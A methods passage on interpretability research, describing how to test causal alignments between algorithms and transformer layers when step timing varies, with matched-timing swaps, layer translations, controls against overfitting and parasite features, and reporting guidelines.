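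Jain and Manolios compared skipping refinement with input–output equivalence, which requires only that the two systems end in the same state if they start in the same state and both finish. With a 15-minute limit, automatic checkers failed to prove input–output equivalence for most designs, but three of the four checkers solved every design with skipping refinement. Jain and Manolios attribute this partly to the limits on skipping and the ranks for stuttering, which let a checker compare the systems a few steps at a time.

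A processor's design determines how many instructions it can complete per cycle, but a transformer layer has no comparable figure. The parity example shows that one layer can replace any number of steps if it uses a different method. In that case, raising B is a poor solution, and the analyst should replace the step-by-step algorithm with "count the ones, then take the remainder".

For the two-hop lookup, B = 2 already removes every guarantee, because one layer may then go straight from the question to the answer. An analyst who allows B = 2 should also report the share of questions on which s1 appears as a separate state that passes the swap test. For the remaining questions, the evidence supports only the claim that the outputs agree.

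## Testing an alignment whose timing varies

An alignment with variable timing is easier to fit than a fixed one, because the analyst can keep trying timings until the swaps work. For a fair test, the analyst must determine each input's timing before scoring any swaps. The analyst can then use a matched-timing swap, which reads a variable from the source at the layer where the source holds it and writes it into the base at the layer where the base holds it. An ordinary interchange intervention uses the same layer for both.

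### The procedure

The analyst divides the inputs into three sets, one for fitting, one for making choices and one for the final score, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Write down the algorithm, the largest number of steps that one layer may complete, and the permitted reading functions, such as linear subspaces of at most 64 dimensions.
2. On the fitting set, find the place of each variable at each layer and measure the step timing of each input.
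3. On the second set, choose a rule that predicts the timing of a new input. Then freeze the rule, the places and all thresholds.
4. On the test set, use the rule to assign each input one layer for each variable.
5. For each pair of test inputs, copy the variable from the source at the source's layer to the base at the base's layer, and let the remaining layers run.
6. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and report IIA separately for each pair of timing groups.

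Li and colleagues set a precedent for the timing rule by training classifiers to predict which inputs an alignment explains. For their logic task, one classifier used the truth values of three parts of the formula and another used features from a sparse autoencoder. Both could sort new inputs, and their predictions largely agreed. A timing rule could similarly use the wording of the question, or it could run a frozen decoder on the unmodified input and choose the first layer with a stable reading. The rule must not use the results of any swap on the test set.

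Errors in the rule lower the score even if the network follows the algorithm perfectly. If the rule is right for a share q of the inputs and every mistimed swap fails, the expected IIA is q², because the rule must pick the right layer for both the base and the source. A rule that is right for 90% of inputs therefore gives an expected IIA of 81%. After scoring, the analyst can estimate q by measuring swap windows on some of the test inputs. If q is 90% and IIA is 60%, timing errors do not explain the whole shortfall.

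### Matched swaps in the two-group network

The earlier six-layer network holds the bridge entity s1 after layers 2 and 3 for questions in group A, and after layers 4 and 5 for questions in group B. Suppose the rule assigns layer 2 to group A and layer 4 to group B. The base is again the question about the spouse of the performer of Imagine, and the source is the one about the birthplace of the director of Jaws.

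| Base | Source | Read from the source after | Write to the base after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | layer 2 | layer 2 | Kate Capshaw |
| A | B | layer 4 | layer 2 | Kate Capshaw |
| B | A | layer 2 | layer 4 | Kate Capshaw |
| B | B | layer 4 | layer 4 | Kate Capshaw |

Every intervention takes the representation of Steven Spielberg from the source run and inserts it into the base run between that run's own first and second lookups. IIA is therefore 100%, compared with 25% for the best fixed layer when the groups were equal in size.

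The scores would differ if group B used another method. Group B might answer by association without forming a bridge entity, form one but not use it to answer, or use one that it stores differently from group A. The table shows the matched-swap scores if the analyst still reads and writes at layer 4 for group B.

| Base | Source | B follows the algorithm | B has no bridge entity | B does not use its bridge entity | B stores it differently |
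|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A | B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All pairs | | 100% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

A fixed swap after layer 2 cannot distinguish the first two cases. Matching the timing raises the score to 100% if group B is late, but leaves it at 25% if there is no bridge entity to swap.

The last two columns have the same average, so the analyst needs the separate scores to distinguish them. If group B does not use its bridge entity, swaps fail whenever the base comes from group B. If the two groups store the entity differently, swaps work within each group and fail between them. In their logic task, Li and colleagues found high scores within groups and low scores between them because the hypothesis was missing a variable. With variable timing, the same pattern could also arise because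 the two layers encode the same person differently. The analyst should rule this out before concluding that the groups use different algorithms.

Drawing pairs at random can leave some combinations of timing groups almost untested. If 95% of the inputs belong to group A, 1,000 random pairs will include only two or three with both inputs from group B. Drawing the same number of pairs for each combination is better. With five timing groups and 100 pairs per combination, the test takes 2,500 swaps for each variable.

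### Translating between layers

The example assumes that the slot for s1 uses the same code at every layer. If a trained transformer uses different codes, the analyst has to translate the vector before writing it.

Let z_s be the source's coordinates in the place for s1 at layer l, and z_b the base's coordinates in the place for s1 at layer m. The swap then changes the base's residual stream to

x_b(m) + U_m (M z_s − z_b)

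where the columns of U_m are perpendicular unit vectors that span the place at layer m, and M is a matrix that translates from layer l to layer m. The base's coordinates become M z_s, and everything outside the place stays the same.

One way to obtain such a matrix is to run many inputs through the model and fit a linear regression from their vectors at one layer to their vectors at a later one. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) uses this method to skip the intermediate layers. The method is risky for a timing test because the regression may learn to do some of those layers' work. For a question in group B, after layer 2 the stream holds only the question, but after layer 4 it holds s1. A regression between those layers would learn to map questions to people, as far as a linear map can.

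The analyst can avoid this by matching vectors that represent the same person instead of vectors from the same input. For each person, they average z after layer 2 over the group A questions where it represents that person, and do the same after layer 4 for group B. They then fit M to these pairs of averages. M does not need to perform a lookup, because both averages in a pair already represent the lookup's result.

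M should also work for people who were not used to fit it, since only a test on new people can show whether the translation is real. In 64 dimensions, a linear map with an added constant vector has 4,160 parameters, which is almost always enough to fit 65 people exactly, even if the analyst pairs them at random.

Fitting a separate map for every pair of layers takes a lot of data. A 32-layer model has 992 ordered pairs of different layers. A cheaper method is to translate every layer into one common code and then back out of it, which needs only one map per layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) does this with the maps from the tuned lens, the decoder that translates each layer toward the final one. If A_l and b_l are the matrix and constant vector for layer l, the full translation from layer l to layer m is

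x(m) ≈ A_m⁻¹ (A_l x(l) + b_l − b_m)

Even one full map per component can require many parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) calculates that separate maps for all 6L + 2 components it studies in an L-layer model would together have nearly half as many parameters as the model. Translating only the place for s1 requires far fewer parameters.

Nearby layers may need no translation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that a map trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy. But these maps are trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, so the model may still encode a bridge entity differently at each layer. The analyst can check by swapping activations between two inputs that share a bridge entity, which should leave the output unchanged. These swaps should not count toward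 IIA, because a swap that has no effect would also pass.

### Back-patching as a precedent

Biran and colleagues already moved vectors from later layers to earlier ones, without translating them, in their back-patching experiments. This corrected some of the model's wrong answers, which shows that an earlier layer can sometimes use a later layer's vector as it is.

The success of a patch depended on its source and target layers. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine") worked more often when the vector came from a lower layer, where the model usually identifies the bridge entity. They never worked when the target was one of the highest layers. At the last token of the prompt, patches worked more often from upper layers into lower ones. *Patchscopes* (2024), which introduced the decoding technique of the same name, reports a similar limit for Vicuna 13B on 46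 two-step questions, where inserting a vector into layers 6 to 16 worked best. The paper suggests that patches at later layers failed because the model had already processed the second relation and copied the result to the last token. In a matched-timing swap, this corresponds to writing to the base after its swap window has closed.

In back-patching, unlike in a matched-timing swap, the base and the source are the same input. If back-patching corrects an answer, this shows that extra processing helped, but not that a different bridge entity would lead to a different answer. Liu and colleagues attribute many wrong answers to the model not fully recalling facts or not fully extracting the answer. On their account, a second pass through the lower layers could help by recalling more facts, even if the model does not work through the hops in order.

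*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026), which studies how models remember sounds over several turns of conversation, comes closer to a matched-timing swap. It takes a vector from a successful run at the layer where a linear probe worked best and inserts it into a failed run of the same class at various layers. Inserting it eight layers earlier improved accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. The paper concludes that the relevant information is concentrated in the middle and upper layers. However, it inserted the vectors without translating them, so the gain could also be small because the earlier layer encodes the information differently.

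Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, used back-patching on three models that accept both images and text. They noticed that the vectors for an image come to resemble those for an equivalent text only in later layers, after the model has begun passing the information on. Moving these later vectors back to earlier layers raised accuracy on image questions by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text.

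Two features of their study are useful for timing tests. They chose one source layer and one target layer for each model and task, instead of accepting any pair that worked for a question. They also back-patched the text versions to check whether extra processing alone would help. The gains on text were smaller in about 79% of cases, which suggests that extra processing does not explain all of the improvement.

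### How freedom in timing inflates scores

Three steps can finish in 12 layers in 220 ways, if each layer completes at most one step. Suppose a network does not follow the algorithm, but each timing still has a 1% chance of passing on any given input, independently of the others. The chance that at least one timing passes is

1 − 0.99²²⁰ ≈ 0.89

An analyst who picks the best timing for each input after seeing the results would therefore report a score of about 89% for an algorithm the network does not follow.

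This estimate is too high because it assumes the timings are independent, and timings that share layers tend to pass or fail together. If the 220 timings behaved like 20 independent ones, the best would pass about 18% of the time, which is still 18 times the true rate.

The inflation is much smaller if all inputs share one timing. With 100 inputs and the same 1% chance, the best of the 220 timings would typically score only 4% or 5%. The inflation therefore comes mainly from choosing a timing separately for each input, which is also what makes variable timing useful. A frozen rule still lets the timing vary between inputs, but it assigns each test input exactly one timing, so there are no alternatives to choose from.

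The same arithmetic applies to back-patching. A 32-layer model has 496 ways to choose a later source layer and an earlier target layer. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of correcting a wrong answer, at least one would succeed on 39% of questions. Biran and colleagues report success rates of 32% to 66%, but they count a question as a success if any pair worked, so the rates alone cannot rule out chance. The concentration of successes in particular layers is better evidence of a systematic effect. Biran and colleagues also report that 100% of the correct answers stayed correct, but this too required only one successful pair per question.

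The analyst can also overfit while looking for the rule. A rule that divides the inputs into two groups can assign any of the 220 timings to each group, which gives 48,400 combinations for each way of dividing the inputs. The analyst therefore needs to choose the rule using a set of inputs separate from the test set.

### When the reading functions are unrestricted

Freezing the timing rule is not enough if the reading functions can fit anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm and any network, some map aligns the two. The map may apply any reversible transformation to each layer's activity, and the analyst then assigns separate transformed coordinates to the algorithm's variables. The theorem covers swaps of values that actual inputs or earlier swaps can produce.

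The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activity at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activity that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The paper shows that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision. The third can fail if a model's output layer is too narrow to produce every possible answer, though the paper cites evidence that this is rarely a problem in practice.

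The proof assigns each variable one coordinate in one layer and builds the maps layer by layer. Suppose s1 belongs to layer 2. Since the activity there identifies the input, the map can compute "John Lennon" from it and store that value in the coordinate for s1. When the analyst replaces that value with "Steven Spielberg", the reverse map must return activity from which the remaining layers produce "Kate Capshaw". The third assumption guarantees that such activity exists, so the reverse map can be defined to return it, and the network itself need not have performed either lookup.

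The proof works for any choice of layers that keeps the variables in order and leaves enough room, so an unrestricted map in a six-layer network could place s1 after layer 1, 3 or 5 equally well. The theorem also applies to an algorithm padded with invented waiting steps, since the padded version is an ordinary causal model that gives the same answers. A perfect score with unrestricted maps is therefore no evidence of when a step happened.

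The paper's experiments show the same loss of information about layers. The network that compared two pairs of objects had three hidden layers. With linear maps, IIA for two candidate algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which could help an analyst locate the computation. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect for both algorithms at every layer. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

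The researchers used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters for the task of naming the person who receives something. The algorithm's one variable represented the order in which the names appear. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible maps reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Linear maps reached nearly perfect IIA only on the fully trained model.

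The theorem does not guarantee that an analyst can learn such a map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, IIA on the test set was low. New questions about people used in training are therefore a weaker test than questions about new people. For a two-hop lookup, the test set should contain bridge entities that appear in neither of the other two sets.

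The paper recommends linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant variable linearly. Otherwise, according to the paper, there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, and it suggests examining the trade-off between complexity and accuracy.

### Parasite features

Restricting the maps to linear ones only partly solves the problem, because linear maps can still find parasite features. A parasite feature links a direction that separates inputs by some property to a direction that changes the output, even though the network never connects the two. Sutter and colleagues call these the discriminative direction and the steering direction.

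They prove that a linear map can link the two if the inputs form sufficiently tight groups along the discriminative direction. The map has to amplify the difference between the groups until it can change any output. If the groups are at least 2δ apart and the required push is at most P, an amplification of P / 2δ is enough. The same map also amplifies small differences within a group, and these must not change the output. If the spread within a group is s and every input is at least g away from the steering threshold, the condition is

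(P / 2δ) × s < g

For example, if the groups are 2 units apart and the largest push is 6, the map amplifies differences by a factor of three. A spread of 0.5 then becomes 1.5, so every input must be more than 1.5 units from the threshold. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

Their arithmetic experiment is more worrying than the other because it tested an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. In two-digit addition, a carry variable records whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not align this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but maps with one extra two-dimensional linear step achieved high accuracy.

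Sutter and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces. If the model depended on this subspace to carry digits, accuracy should have fallen much further. Because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, Sutter and colleagues treat this as strong evidence rather than proof that the model does not depend on the subspace.

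They also moved inputs to many points in the subspace and recorded how the output changed. In a control experiment on real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the original inputs all lay in a region where the output did not change, and the regions that changed it lay in another direction.

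A matched-timing swap adds another way for parasite features to arise, because the analyst reads from one layer and writes to another. The discriminative direction can be in the source's layer and the steering direction in the base's. Suppose group B answers by association and the analyst trains the translation to make the output correct. The translation could learn to turn "Steven Spielberg" after layer 2 into a push toward "Kate Capshaw" after layer 4. The swap would then pass even though group B has no bridge entity. The analyst can avoid this particular problem by fitting the translation to vectors for the same person, and never to the outputs of swaps.

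Testing on new inputs may not expose a parasite feature. The maps Sutter and colleagues found also worked on test inputs, because the carry has only two values and the same push works for many sums. By contrast, a bridge entity can be any of thousands of people, so a translation that only memorized pushes toward particular answers should fail on new people.

The authors recommend checking whether an apparent pathway is parasitic. They do not recommend giving up more flexible maps, since networks may encode some variables in ways that rotations cannot capture. For timing, the analyst can repeat the removal test at several layers. In group A, removing s1 after layer 2 should damage the answer, but removing it after layer 4 should not, because the network has already used it. The analyst can also check whether the vector written into the base resembles the vectors that layer normally contains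 for that person.

### Controls

To test whether the predicted timings matter, the analyst can shuffle them among the test inputs at random. In the two-group network with equal groups, each input then has an even chance of getting the right layer. Both inputs in a pair are right only 25% of the time, so the score should fall from 100% to 25%. If group A contains 90% of the inputs, shuffling leaves most timings unchanged, and the score falls only to 67%. A small drop can mean that timing hardly varies, that the value stays usable for many layers, or that the rule is poor. In each case, the analyst has little evidence that the rule predicts timing.

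Fitting an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the fitting itself. The analyst has to repeat the whole procedure, including the search for places, translations and the timing rule. Maps reused from the trained network would almost certainly fail, and that failure would not show how easily the procedure fits a network that has learned nothing.

Swaps at random places provide another baseline. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares swaps of selected attention heads with swaps of the same number of heads from outside the proposed circuit, at the same token positions. It also uses sources that share the rule in the prompt but contain different tokens, to measure how much of the effect depends on the tokens. A timing test can swap random subspaces of the same size at the same pairs of layers. If these swaps work as well as swaps at the place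 proposed for s1, that place is not special.

Comparing the algorithm with a rival shows whether the test can distinguish between explanations. The rival should have the same number of steps and variables, the same choice of timings, and maps of the same complexity. For the two-hop lookup, a rival could first combine the relations into "spouse of the performer" and then apply the combined relation to Imagine. If the source is "The birthplace of the performer of Jolene is", swapping in its bridge entity should produce Dolly Parton's husband, Carl Dean, while swapping in its combined relation should produce John Lennon's birthplace, Liverpool. If both algorithms score equally well with their own places and timings, the result does not favor either.

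Testing an algorithm that is almost certainly wrong is also worthwhile. Sutter and colleagues were able to use the same discriminative direction to change sums by numbers other than 10, although no sensible method of addition has such a carry. For the two-hop lookup, the analyst could pair each bridge entity with the spouse of a randomly chosen person and repeat the whole procedure. A high score on new people would mean the maps can produce almost any result.

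### What to report

A reader can judge an alignment with variable timing only if the analyst reports how much freedom it had. The report should state:

- the algorithm, including the rule for waiting and the largest number of steps per layer
- the type and size of the reading functions and translations, and the data used to fit them
- the token positions, decoder and thresholds used to measure timing
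- the number of timings and rules considered, and whether the analyst chose them before seeing the test results
- the accuracy of the timing rule on new inputs
- the share of inputs with no measurable timing, and how the score treats them
- IIA for each pair of timing groups, with the number of swaps and a margin of error
- the best score for a single fixed layer, on the same pairs
- the scores for shuffled timings, an untrained network, random places and rival algorithms
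- the effect of removing each variable before and after the network uses it

The margin of error should account for each input appearing in many pairs. If the analyst tests all 2,450 ordered pairs of 50 inputs, the results are not independent, since one unusual input affects 98 of them. Resampling the inputs instead of the pairs gives a more realistic margin.
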